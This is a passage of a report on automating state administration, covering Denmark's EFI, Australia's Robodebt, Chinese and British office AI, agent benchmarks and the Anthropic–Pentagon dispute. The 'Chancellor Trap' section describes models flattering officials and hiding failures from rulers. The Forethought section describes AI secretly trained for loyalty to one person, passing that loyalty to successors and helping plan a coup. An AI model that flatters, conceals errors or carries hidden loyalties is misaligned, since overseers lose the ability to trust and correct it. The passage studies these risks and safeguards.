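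Public arrears stood at 74.2 billion kroner (about $11 billion) at the end of August 2015. EFI didn't cause all of this, since arrears were already rising before it started. The ministry told Folketinget in 2015 that it could not isolate the system's effect. Eticas Foundation puts the loss from expired and uncollected claims in the billions of kroner. The supplier, KMD, settled for 200 million kroner, according to Ritzau's *KMD betaler 200 mio. kr. for det problemramte EFI-system*. The replacement system was to cost about 1.3 billion kroner, according to a budget document for Folketinget.

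Today's language models could compare the program with the statutes, write test cases and identify debts with contradictory dates. If the authority had run such checks in 2012, it might have found many of the errors before they affected anyone's wages.

But a model can't recover a date that nobody recorded. It could estimate the date from similar cases, and might usually be right, but a court would not accept a likely date as grounds for taking part of someone's pay. A model also can't settle what an unclear law means. Parliament or the courts have to do that, and officials must then correct the old records or write off the debts.

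Denmark stopped using EFI because its deductions were unlawful, although the computer was able to make them. A government that cared less about the law could have left EFI running, as Australia's did for several years with a system that used tax data to raise welfare debts.

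## Welfare and office work: Robodebt and government AI agents

The Australian system, which the public called Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019. The Department of Human Services used it to reclaim welfare benefits it thought it had overpaid. The software only compared welfare records with tax records and did some division, yet it let the department write to as many people in a week as its staff had previously investigated in a year.

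### A year's pay divided by 26

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office had records only of what each employer had paid her over a longer period, often the whole financial year. Robodebt treated this total as if she had earned it in equal fortnightly amounts, a method called income averaging.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13, so her income for the year is A$26,000. She claims benefits only while she has no job. In a simplified version of the real rules, a person with no income receives A$500 a fortnight, and this payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

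| Per fortnight | While working | While jobless |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | no claim | A$50 |

On paper, the state has now overpaid her by A$450 in each of the 13 jobless fortnights:

13 × A$450 = A$5,850

With the scheme's 10% penalty, she owes A$6,435, although she declared everything correctly.

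Averaging income gives the right answer for someone with the same wage all year. It fails for students and casual workers, so the software penalised people for taking part-time and casual work. A policy expert who reported to the official inquiry notes in The Conversation that Australia had changed its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take such work.

A frontier model given the same data would have had the same problem as Robodebt, because nobody can tell from an annual income total which fortnights a person worked. Employers could give exact dates but didn't have to, so somebody had to ask them.

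### From 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week

Before Robodebt, the department's computers had long compared tax and welfare records, but a mismatch only prompted an officer to look at the file. The Royal Commission, the official inquiry, describes the old procedure in its overview, reproduced in the law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Officers chose about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply details.

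Robodebt was to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and the government later added five more years. The department sent each recipient a letter telling them to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they didn't reply, or couldn't supply details that the department accepted, the system averaged their income and raised a debt. It did the same if they confirmed the employer's figure, which many people did because the annual total was correct. The department didn't warn them in the letter that this would happen.

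In this report's terms, the department moved from assistance to something close to replacement. It deliberately left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to use the website. Recipients now had to prove they owed nothing, sometimes for periods five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

The Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, the opening chapter of a Senate inquiry's 2017 report, says the department had outsourced the checking to the recipients. If each of the 20,000 people who received a letter in a given week spent five hours looking for old payslips, they did 100,000 hours of unpaid work, equivalent to a week's work by 2,500 full-time officials.

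Only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots contacted the department, and some of the rest had presumably moved house since they last claimed. The department rolled out the online system in September 2016 anyway, without properly evaluating the pilots. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had processed.

We don't know how many of the debts were wrong. The Goulburn Post reported that more than 36,000 of the 217,000 notices sent in the second half of 2016, or about 17%, led to no debt. This understates the errors because it leaves out everyone who never saw the letter, couldn't find their payslips or paid because they assumed the government was right. When recipients reached a specialist, the debt often shrank. The Senate inquiry heard from Michael, whose debt fell from A$3,000 to A$50, and from Ian, a pensioner whose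 A$7,000 debt fell to zero.

The software was very simple. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's description of it as "extremely rigid", a set of business rules that could perform only specific actions until a person changed them. It also had ordinary bugs. For example, it could count the same wages twice when it failed to recognise two spellings of an employer's name as the same firm.

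### What the scheme cost

Sources give different numbers of victims because they count different things. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. *Accountability and justice*, a 2022 Senate report, estimates that about 433,000 people had illegitimate debts. About 381,000 of them had paid something back and received refunds.

The government had expected large savings. AAP reports the planned and actual savings, and the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* gives the Commission's estimate of the costs.

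| | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Savings the government planned | 4,700 |
| Savings it achieved | 406 |
| Cost of running, suspending and winding back the scheme | 971 |
| Net cost | 565 |
| Refunds to about 381,000 people | 746 |
| Debts the government cancelled | 1,751 |

The scheme was failing financially well before a court stopped it. In the second half of 2016 the department demanded A$300 million and collected A$24 million. Some people repaid as little as A$5 a week, and at that rate a A$3,000 debt takes more than eleven years to clear. The forecasts also treated every discrepancy as a likely debt, although officers had already reviewed the most promising files for those years.

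The website worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of staff, on short contracts or through labour-hire firms, to deal with enquiries. Automating the decision created work at the next step, as it would for the parking authority in the earlier example.

In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation for harm, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people had registered claims, which makes the average A$3,800 each. The New Daily (2026) puts the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. The Commission also connected the debts with the suicides of two young men and was confident that there had been others.

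### How an unlawful scheme lasted four years

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that Cabinet approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the scheme needed no new legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing this proposal, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. The Commission cleared four other people of corrupt conduct and referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

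The Ombudsman concluded in an April 2017 report that the debts were accurate, given the information available, and ministers used the report to answer their critics. A tribunal still cancelled individual debts because averaging income could not prove them. The department applied each ruling only to the case in question and kept averaging everyone else's income. It could do this without public notice because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In 2018 a law firm also found against averaging in draft advice, but officials never had the firm finish it.

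Two recipients then went to the Federal Court. In the first case, the department recalculated the woman's debt as zero, hoping to end the proceedings without a ruling on averaging. It also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on such questions, who told it in September 2019 that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. That November the minister stopped the practice, and the government settled the second case with a court declaration to the same effect.

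So trivial software can replace officials on a large scale if a government tolerates its mistakes, but Robodebt shows that the government may still not get what it wants. A ruler who answered to no court could have kept the A$746 million, avoided some of the A$971 million in costs (which includes winding the scheme back), and closed the telephone lines. He would still have collected slowly from people with little money, and he would no longer have known who had been overpaid. Averaging works much better for taking money from the poor or frightening them than for finding out who is cheating.

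The Danish collection system EFI failed in a similar way, because the law required facts that the database lacked. Finding such facts means writing to an employer, reading the reply and noticing that a payslip covers the wrong month. Until recently only people could do this, but language models can now do some of it.

### The digital staff of Futian

Futian, a district of Shenzhen in southern China, announced in February 2025 that it was using 70 "digital employees" based on DeepSeek for 240 kinds of task. These are software tools, which newspapers called AI civil servants. Each does a narrow range of office work, such as correcting the format of official documents, drafting texts, sending residents' requests to the right department or reminding offices of deadlines.

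The district government said that its tools corrected formatting with more than 95% accuracy and cut document review time by 90%. It also said that the share of residents' requests that reached the right department had risen from 70% to 95%, which would reduce misdirected requests from 300 to 50 in every 1,000. All these figures come from the government that bought the system and wanted to promote it, and it did not publish a test that outsiders could repeat.

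A misdirected request also does little harm, because the wrong office sends it on and the resident waits a few days longer. Wrongly refusing her a benefit could leave her unable to pay rent, and Futian's announcement included no comparable accuracy figure for such decisions.

Futian's rules require each tool to have a human "guardian" who supervises it and answers for its work, so a person still signs off on the tasks the district has automated. Whether this is assistance or delegation depends on how many documents each guardian has to approve. At 40 a day, a guardian can spend about ten minutes reading each one, but at 1,000 a day, he has less than half a minute.

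### British trials of office assistants

In a trial from the end of September to December 2024, the British government gave 20,000 officials Microsoft 365 Copilot, a language-model assistant inside programs such as Word and Outlook. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day.

Saving 26 minutes a day is about 6% of a 7.4-hour working day. For 20,000 people, that equals the working time of nearly 1,200 officials. However, the users estimated the savings themselves, and they may not remember accurately how long a task took before they got the new tool. The savings are also spread across many people. An office of ten who each save 26 minutes a day frees about six-tenths of one person's working time, but it can't cut staff by that amount unless it reorganises the work.

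The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own 1,000-licence Copilot pilot over roughly the same months. In timed tasks, users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and somewhat better than colleagues without the tool, but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive. These 2024 assistants acted only when prompted, and newer ones can probably analyse spreadsheets better. However, savings of a few minutes at a time are hard to turn into fewer posts, whichever model is used.

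Abu Dhabi has promised more. In January 2025 its government announced a 13 billion dirham (about $3.5 billion) strategy to automate all of its processes by 2027, with more than 200 AI applications. Meeting this target would not by itself show that AI had replaced officials, because a process would count as automated whether a database filled in a form or an AI agent granted a benefit.

### Tests of clerical agents

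An AI agent that replaces a clerk has to use the same software, produce work of the same quality, and do so every time. Researchers test these three abilities with separate benchmarks.

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether agents can operate ordinary computer software. At its launch in June 2026, agents fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Full completion matters in an office because finding out what a half-finished case still lacks may take as long as starting again. However, the best score on the first OSWorld rose from 12% in April 2024 to roughly the human level of 72% in less than two years.

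OpenAI's GDPval (2025) tests the quality of AI models' finished work in 44 occupations, including compliance officers, social workers and police supervisors. Experienced professionals compare a model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with one by a human expert, without knowing which is which. At launch in September 2025, the best model equalled or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December, and newer models may well do better.

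GDPval gives the model the relevant files and a clear assignment, whereas a caseworker often has to find out what is missing. A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losing work is. If 71 of 100 reports are as good as an expert's, one of the other 29 could still order the eviction of the wrong family.

The customer-service benchmark τ-bench (2024) measures repeated success. An agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and must follow the company's rules, for example on whether a ticket is refundable. Software then checks whether the agent has left the database in the correct state. The researchers gave each task to the agent several times and counted how often it succeeded every time. If an agent has a 95% chance on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it succeeds eight times in a row with a probability of:

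0.95⁸ ≈ 66%

In the original tests, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single attempt, and fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks on all eight attempts. By December 2025, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.2 completed 98.7% of the telephone-company tasks on a single attempt in τ²-bench, a later version of the tests. Under the same assumption of independence, it would complete a task eight times in a row about 90% of the time.

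These results suggest that language models can already handle routine enquiries with fixed rules, but are less dependable when a case involves several programs. A lawful version of Robodebt would require both kinds of work. If agents investigated all 866,857 discrepancies and got 1% of them wrong, they would make nearly 8,700 mistakes. That error rate might be lower than the old officers' and far lower than that of averaging, but the state would still need a working appeals system.

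### The Chancellor Trap

A ruler who has such agents has to find out somehow whether they do the work properly. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that automated administration can hide its failures from him and gradually take over his judgement, while he keeps his formal authority. The name refers to the ministers of imperial China, who governed by controlling what the emperor read. Niu draws on three episodes:

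- Under the Qin dynasty, the minister Zhao Gao presented a deer to the court and called it a horse. He then prosecuted the officials who had called it a deer, so nobody dared to contradict him. Niu compares this with language models that learn from human ratings and tend to tell users what they want to hear.
- Under the Tang, the eunuchs who carried documents to the emperor came to decide which ones he saw first. A report of a famine that arrived after he had approved a war could not influence his decision. Today, search software decides which documents a model reads before it answers.
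- Under the Ming, secretaries attached a draft reply to each document. The emperor could reject it, but he would then have had to work out another answer himself, so he usually approved. An official with a fluent draft from a language model is in the same position.

All of this can happen without a power-seeking AI if checking or rejecting an answer takes more effort than accepting it, as it did for the Home Office's asylum officials and Shanghai's prosecutors.

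Niu also cites Robodebt, claiming that the system insulated Cabinet from the effects of its policy and kept the scheme going long after complaints would have brought down a manual bureaucracy. The claim about insulation is partly right. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, which made them hard to challenge, and the missing telephone number kept complaints away from staff. But newspapers were widely reporting wrong debts within four months of the full launch, and the Australian Senate notes that the government did not adopt a committee's June 2017 recommendation to pause the scheme. Ministers could know about the failure, and they chose to defend the scheme. The officials who misled Cabinet's advisers and the Ombudsman did so by leaving things out of documents, a method that predates automation.

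The paper's statistical evidence is weak. Niu compares ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024 and finds that, on average, when a country put more of its administration online, it became less likely to have any AI failure in a public database of incidents that year. An increase of 0.1 in the United Nations' index of online services, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident, but the estimate is only marginally significant. A second method gives a clearer result but uses only six countries and 48 observations. Once a country had any incidents, more online services were not associated with a lower rate of them.

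Niu acknowledges that even a strong correlation could mean either that countries with better digital administration hide more failures or that they have fewer. The incident database also includes failures by private companies, which a government's online services are unlikely to conceal. The sample contains no dictatorship, although a ruler without a free press or independent courts would have more reason to worry about hidden failures, since the press and courts eventually exposed Robodebt.

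Niu proposes several safeguards. For important decisions, the software would keep a record of the documents it left out, and officials would have to look at the evidence before approving a draft. Another model or person would have to argue the opposite case. All of these safeguards slow the work down, which removes part of the saving that made automation attractive.

A ruler could also have trustworthy officials reinvestigate a random sample of decisions by hand. With a sample of 400, they could estimate the share of wrong decisions to within about five percentage points, whether the system has made 10,000 decisions or ten million. A sample of that size from the 2015 pilots, with a call to each employer, would probably have revealed what was wrong with income averaging, and checking it would have taken a few officials several weeks. The ruler would have to find officials who are competent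 enough to recognise the errors and not afraid to report them.

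## Whether replacement needs frontier models or only reliable, cheap ones

Governments have automated some of this work almost completely and some of it hardly at all.

| Task | Technology | Measured error | People still needed | What a stronger model would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging suspects in Xinjiang | Database matching, simple rules | None published | Officers to visit, question and detain | Fewer innocent people flagged, if the records hold enough information |
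| Sorting intercepted Arabic | Language models trained on dialect | None published | Analysts, dialect specialists, soldiers | Better understanding of slang |
| Spotting listed faces in London | Face recognition | One false alert per 300,000 faces; 21% of listed people's passes missed in tests | Officers to check, stop and arrest | Somewhat fewer misses |
| Recommending arrests and sentences in Shanghai | Scoring, later language models | None published | Police, prosecutors, judges | Better summaries and drafts |
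| Answering emergency calls | Piloted camera drones | About 67–80% of calls still needed officers | Pilots, officers | More drones per pilot |
| Household chores, a rough stand-in for restraining people | Trained robots, in simulation | 59% of test runs failed | Officers for every arrest | A great deal |
| Checking passports in Europe | Chips, fingerprints, face matching | None published | Officers for registration and rejected travellers | Almost nothing |
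| Summarising asylum interviews | ChatGPT-4 | 9% inaccurate or incomplete | Interviewers, checkers, decision-makers | Fewer omissions |
| Matching wages to tax returns | Databases | 0.3% of such income undeclared in Denmark | Payroll clerks, a few inspectors | Almost nothing |
| Auditing partnerships | Machine learning, auditors | 47% of audits changed nothing | Specialist auditors | Faster tracing of income |
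| Reclaiming Australian benefits | Averaging a year's income | 17% of notices led to no debt, an underestimate | Staff for enquiries and appeals | Letters to employers to get the missing dates |
| Office work on a computer | AI agents | 79% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks not fully completed at launch | Officials to finish and check the work | A great deal |

Four of the twelve tasks have no published error rate, and three of those four can lead to someone's arrest. Writers on AI and state power disagree about how capable the AI has to be, partly because they have different kinds of replacement in mind.

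### A model behind the frontier

Dwarkesh argues that a government doesn't need the best models for surveillance. If the leading American companies refuse to help, he expects officials to run an open-weight model that is "definitely smart enough to note-take a camera feed". He puts the cost at about $30 billion a year and falling.

The argument applies to more than cameras. Once a government has downloaded a model, the developer can't withdraw it, raise the price or find out what the government uses it for. Several of the systems in the table don't use language models.

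A cheap model doesn't have to be as good as an attentive official, because in most places no official is doing the work now. No agency could pay people to watch 100 million cameras. A model that missed a third of what the cameras captured would still record far more than the police do now.

Dwarkesh adds that AI gives everyone more leverage on the assets and authority they already have, and that a government starts with a monopoly on violence. It already has officers to make arrests, so a better supply of names to arrest makes those officers more useful, though it still needs them. Dwarkesh separately expects AI to make up 99% of the workforce within 20 years, including soldiers and police, which would require models that can do far more than take notes.

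### AI that surpasses the experts

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, concerns a much more demanding kind of replacement. It examines how one person or a small group could seize a state using AI that surpasses top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence. The AI would also control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. Forethought accepts that this requires capabilities "far beyond those we see today".

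Such AI would increase the danger of a coup in three ways:

- A head of state could fill the army and the civil service with AI systems that are loyal only to him.
- Somebody inside an AI company could train systems to hide a loyalty to him, and those systems could pass it on when they build their successors.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the best systems and use them to design weapons, plan a takeover or hack the army's robots.

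Forethought estimates that a company could run millions or billions of copies of an AI at once if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain by 2030. It also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. Both projections assume technical progress that may not happen.

The best reason to think that full replacement needs frontier models is that the last few jobs are probably the hardest. A ruler who has automated 95% of his security service still depends on the people who do the other 5%. They repair a robot that has failed in an unfamiliar way, judge whether a general is plotting, or decide what to do in a crisis that no plan covers. A program that sorts messages can't do this work. An automated army also has to withstand hackers and rival armies, so it needs AI that is capable compared with theirs, which a cheap model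 isn't.

But a coup may need less than this. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A plotter might therefore need only a small automated force for a few days. After that, he would need people to collect taxes and staff offices for years, but he could use those who had obeyed the previous government and saw no point in resisting the new one.

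### Protests under surveillance

China's government has excellent surveillance technology, but people still protest. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, written for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) report that digital control has deepened while incidents of public dissent have continued to rise, according to the China Dissent Monitor. They argue that surveillance makes organising harder but does nothing about unpaid wages, seized land or polluted water. People who are angry enough can still organise through friends and neighbours.

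Carrozza and colleagues acknowledge that there might have been many more protests without surveillance, so a rising count doesn't prove that surveillance has failed. Still, the evidence counts against the idea that good technology is enough for control, and a better model would not resolve grievances such as unpaid wages.

How an organisation uses a model can matter more than which model it uses. In September 2026 an American defence official said that at home, with Anthropic's Claude, he could do in 20 minutes what took him four hours on government systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon's platform, GenAI.mil, had strong models, having recently added ChatGPT and Grok, but he couldn't build agents on it or connect it to his inbox. This is one person's estimate, but a twelvefold difference is far more than one would expect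 from switching between leading models.

Missing data and the law stopped Denmark's collection system, and the law eventually stopped Robodebt. Law is a much weaker limit on surveillance in the United States. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who warns that the government is allowed to buy records without a warrant and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, replies that the Pentagon already has sufficient policy on AI and autonomous weapons.

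A court can restrain a government only if the government obeys it. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount the case of Nikolay Glukhin, whom the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified after he demonstrated alone in 2019. He won at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but Russia had stopped recognising the court the year before.

If resistance is the main limit, a government may also get some control from a system that barely works. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff". People censor themselves when they believe an all-knowing algorithm is watching, even where nobody is. The bluff weakens when they see the system make obvious mistakes, so reliability matters even to a ruler who mainly wants to frighten people.

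Carrozza and colleagues expect AI to make the most difference in countries that are becoming more authoritarian but lack China's network of neighbourhood committees and local officials. Such governments can buy ready-made face recognition and camera platforms. Pei doubts that buying the equipment would give them the same control, because China's system depends on people. The two views are compatible if the equipment lets a weak state find a journalist but not supervise a whole city.

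### Tasks, institutions and obedience

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the AI is supposed to replace. Dwarkesh's camera model does a single task, while Forethought's robots and AI officials replace whole institutions, including the people who run them. Carrozza and colleagues ask whether the population obeys, which depends on both how many people are angry and how well the government watches them. All of them could be right, because a cheap model might watch every street in a country whose government still needs 100,000 police officers and faces protests.

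They disagree about how far a government can get with automated tasks alone. Cheap software and a modest police force may be enough if it mostly wants to find and arrest a few hundred organisers. But a government facing millions of people in the streets, as Iran's did in January 2026, needs either loyal gunmen or machines that nobody has yet built. How much it needs therefore depends on how much of the population opposes it, which no benchmark measures.

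### Twenty steps and ten million cases

Cheap systems suffice only if they are reliable, and long tasks make this harder. Suppose a benefits case takes 20 steps, from reading the claim to sending the payment, and one mistake anywhere spoils the result. If mistakes are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the case correctly with a probability of:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

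A system that gets each step right 99.9% of the time gets 98% of cases right. To get 99% of cases right, it needs about 99.95% accuracy per step, or one mistake in 2,000 steps.

If ordinary software checks the work between steps and catches nine out of ten mistakes, which the agent then corrects, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the agent completes 98% of cases. These checks can catch impossible dates and sums that don't add up, but not a plausible misreading of an employer's letter.

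A low error rate can still produce many victims. A state that decides ten million cases a year and gets 1% wrong makes 100,000 wrong decisions. Officials make mistakes too, possibly more. But one official's misunderstanding affects only his own cases, whereas a program repeats the same mistake in every similar case in the country, as Robodebt did.

The government can have people check the decisions. Anastasopoulos and Lian object that this creates a bottleneck in which alerts pile up and the speed and scale that made AI attractive are lost. How bad the bottleneck is depends on how many cases need a person. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and an official works 1,600 hours a year:

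| Who handles the ten million cases | Full-time officials | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0 | 100,000 |
| Software, with people checking the 5% it is least sure of | 52 | 20,000 |
| Software, with people checking every case | 1,042 | Few, if the checks are careful |
| People alone, at half an hour a case | 3,125 | Depends on the officials |

The second row assumes that the doubtful 5% of cases contain four-fifths of the mistakes and that the officials correct them all. If the software's confidence is just as high when it is wrong, checking 5% of the cases catches only 5% of the errors. So a cheap model whose confidence is lower when it is likely to be wrong, together with 52 officials, could be more useful than a more capable model without that property, though a ruler willing to accept 100,000 mistakes needs neither.

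### Whether better models are more reliable

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, that length was 4 hours 49 minutes. For an 80% success rate, it was 27 minutes.

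Frontier models have since become able to complete longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, meaning the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take human experts that long. It warns that METR's current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) finds that METR's time horizon at 80% success has doubled about every four months.

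The two figures for Claude Opus 4.5 make it possible to estimate what longer tasks mean for reliability. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, fall steadily as the task gets longer. With *h* for the length at which the model succeeds half the time and *t* for the length of the task:

odds of success = (*h* ÷ *t*)^0.585

The exponent is the one that gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, at 27 minutes. If it stays the same for later models, the curve gives:

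| Length at 50% success | Length at 80% | Length at 99% | Success on a half-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 7 seconds | 79% |
| 16 hours | 90 minutes | 22 seconds | 88% |
| 1,300 hours | About 120 hours | 30 minutes | 99% |

On this estimate, frontier progress improves reliability, but slowly. Each doubling of *h* multiplies the odds of success on a given task by 1.5. At one doubling every four months, a frontier model's success rate on half-hour tasks would rise from 88% to 99% in a little over two years, and reach 99.9% almost two years after that.

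The second-to-last column is an extrapolation far beyond what METR tested. A few faulty tasks in a test can obscure a 99% success rate, and the 22-second figure is not a precise limit on what a model can be trusted to do. Office work also differs from programming. The general pattern is more believable: a model can improve enormously at hard tasks and still fail at easy ones too often to handle ten million of them unsupervised.

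Training a model for one narrow job can work much faster, as it did for the coffee-making robot in Shanghai. A government that processes the same form millions of times can afford to train a model for that form. It can also have a frontier model write a conventional program, have programmers test it thoroughly to find and fix the model's mistakes, and then run it on cheap computers.

### How far open-weight models lag

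Estimates of the lag run from a few months to a year. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. In late November 2026, Amodei said that American models usually lead Chinese ones by no more than six to twelve months, and that the leading American companies are only a few months apart, according to the Ukrainian site Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*. His estimate covers all Chinese models, but many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. He was explaining why a six-week delay at Anthropic was a serious concession, and a short lead makes that easier to argue.

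Test scores suggest that open-weight models are clearly behind the frontier. In September 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its index of general ability, while Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the leading open-weight model. The index doesn't show how many months of progress that gap represents.

METR's task length doubles one and a half to three times in six to twelve months. If frontier models have a task length of 16 hours, a model six to twelve months behind has one of two to six hours, and by the formula above it succeeds on 69–80% of half-hour tasks instead of 88%. This would be a serious handicap for a government that wanted an AI investigator. The lag doesn't matter for a job that the older model already does well enough, such as sorting residents' requests.

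### Fewer people who can refuse

Partial automation can strengthen a ruler long before anybody could replace a whole police force. If software finds the suspects, he no longer needs the detectives and informants who used to find them, and they can no longer warn a suspect, leak the list or work slowly. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* lists this friction within a large bureaucracy among the things that have always limited what a government can do. It also notes that several South Korean commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse.

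How much the ruler gains depends on who remains. Suppose a commander needs 1,000 riot police and has 1,200. If one in ten refuses, he still has 1,080, and the operation goes ahead. Now suppose that machines do the work and five technicians keep them running, each with a password or skill that the others lack. If each has a one-in-ten chance of refusing, the chance that at least one of them stops the operation is:

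1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

The ruler has replaced a large force that could keep working despite some refusals with a tiny one that can't. He can fix this cheaply by training a second person for each role. The machines then stop only if both people in the same role refuse, which lowers the risk to about 5% if they decide independently. Ten technicians who see each other every day could easily agree to strike, although a few guards could watch all ten, as with remote operators of riot robots.

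Mature technology makes it easier to replace someone who refuses to run it. Thousands of engineers can maintain number-plate readers, and several firms sell the equipment. Far fewer people can keep a frontier model running, and most of them work for a handful of companies. A ruler who worries mainly about refusal may therefore prefer older systems even where a frontier model would do better.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

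AI suppliers can refuse a government's demands, just as officials can. In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for all lawful purposes. Its contract terms barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had been the first advanced AI company to have its tools used at agencies doing classified work.

According to a source quoted in Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026), the last deal offered to Anthropic would have required it to allow the collection or analysis of data on Americans that the government had bought from brokers, including their locations, web browsing and finances. Such purchases can be legal, so a limit to "lawful" use would not have ruled out what Anthropic considered mass surveillance.

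On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for companies from hostile countries, and gave his department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using them too. Substitutes were immediately available. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to any lawful use, and that xAI had won approval for classified work that same week.

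Replacing Claude still took longer than planned. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told Vincent in September that about 90% of the work had moved to other suppliers. In October, after the deadline had passed, the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. People familiar with the matter said analysts had still been using Claude the week before, including for operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Palantir had built Claude deeply into Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence.

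Federal courts have split over the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic under one statute. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record that the government submitted to justify its actions "slim". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, under a different statute, by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,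 expects the court to agree. In the meantime the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

### When a developer's refusal works

Anthropic's refusal forced the Pentagon into months of migration and litigation but did not leave it without AI. Michael, who has a strong incentive to say so, claimed that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster. Even if the substitutes were somewhat worse, they were good enough for the Pentagon to switch during a war.

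A developer can block a government's use of AI for a task only while the government has no adequate substitute. Many substitutes exist for spotting parked cars, so no developer can block that use. One company might be the only source of AI that could plan a war better than any general, and its refusal would matter a great deal. But the government would then have the strongest reasons to force the company to cooperate. Dwarkesh notes that officials had also threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law used to keep steel mills running during the Korean War.

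If every leading company refused, the government could use open-weight models and accept that they lag behind the frontier. Their refusal might therefore delay mass surveillance by about a year, and might not delay the simplest tasks at all. Dwarkesh still thinks Anthropic was right to refuse, because refusing helped establish a norm against such surveillance. Norms can restrain governments through voters, courts and officials, regardless of how good the available models are.

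OpenAI also set some limits of its own on government use. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to the company, its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The effect of these limits depends largely on who defines the terms. Dwarkesh points out that the National Security Agency once collected practically every American phone record under a law that allowed it to obtain records "relevant" to an investigation. To enforce the limits, a supplier also has to know how its customer uses the model, but Forethought notes that government contracts often forbid AI companies to retain any data.

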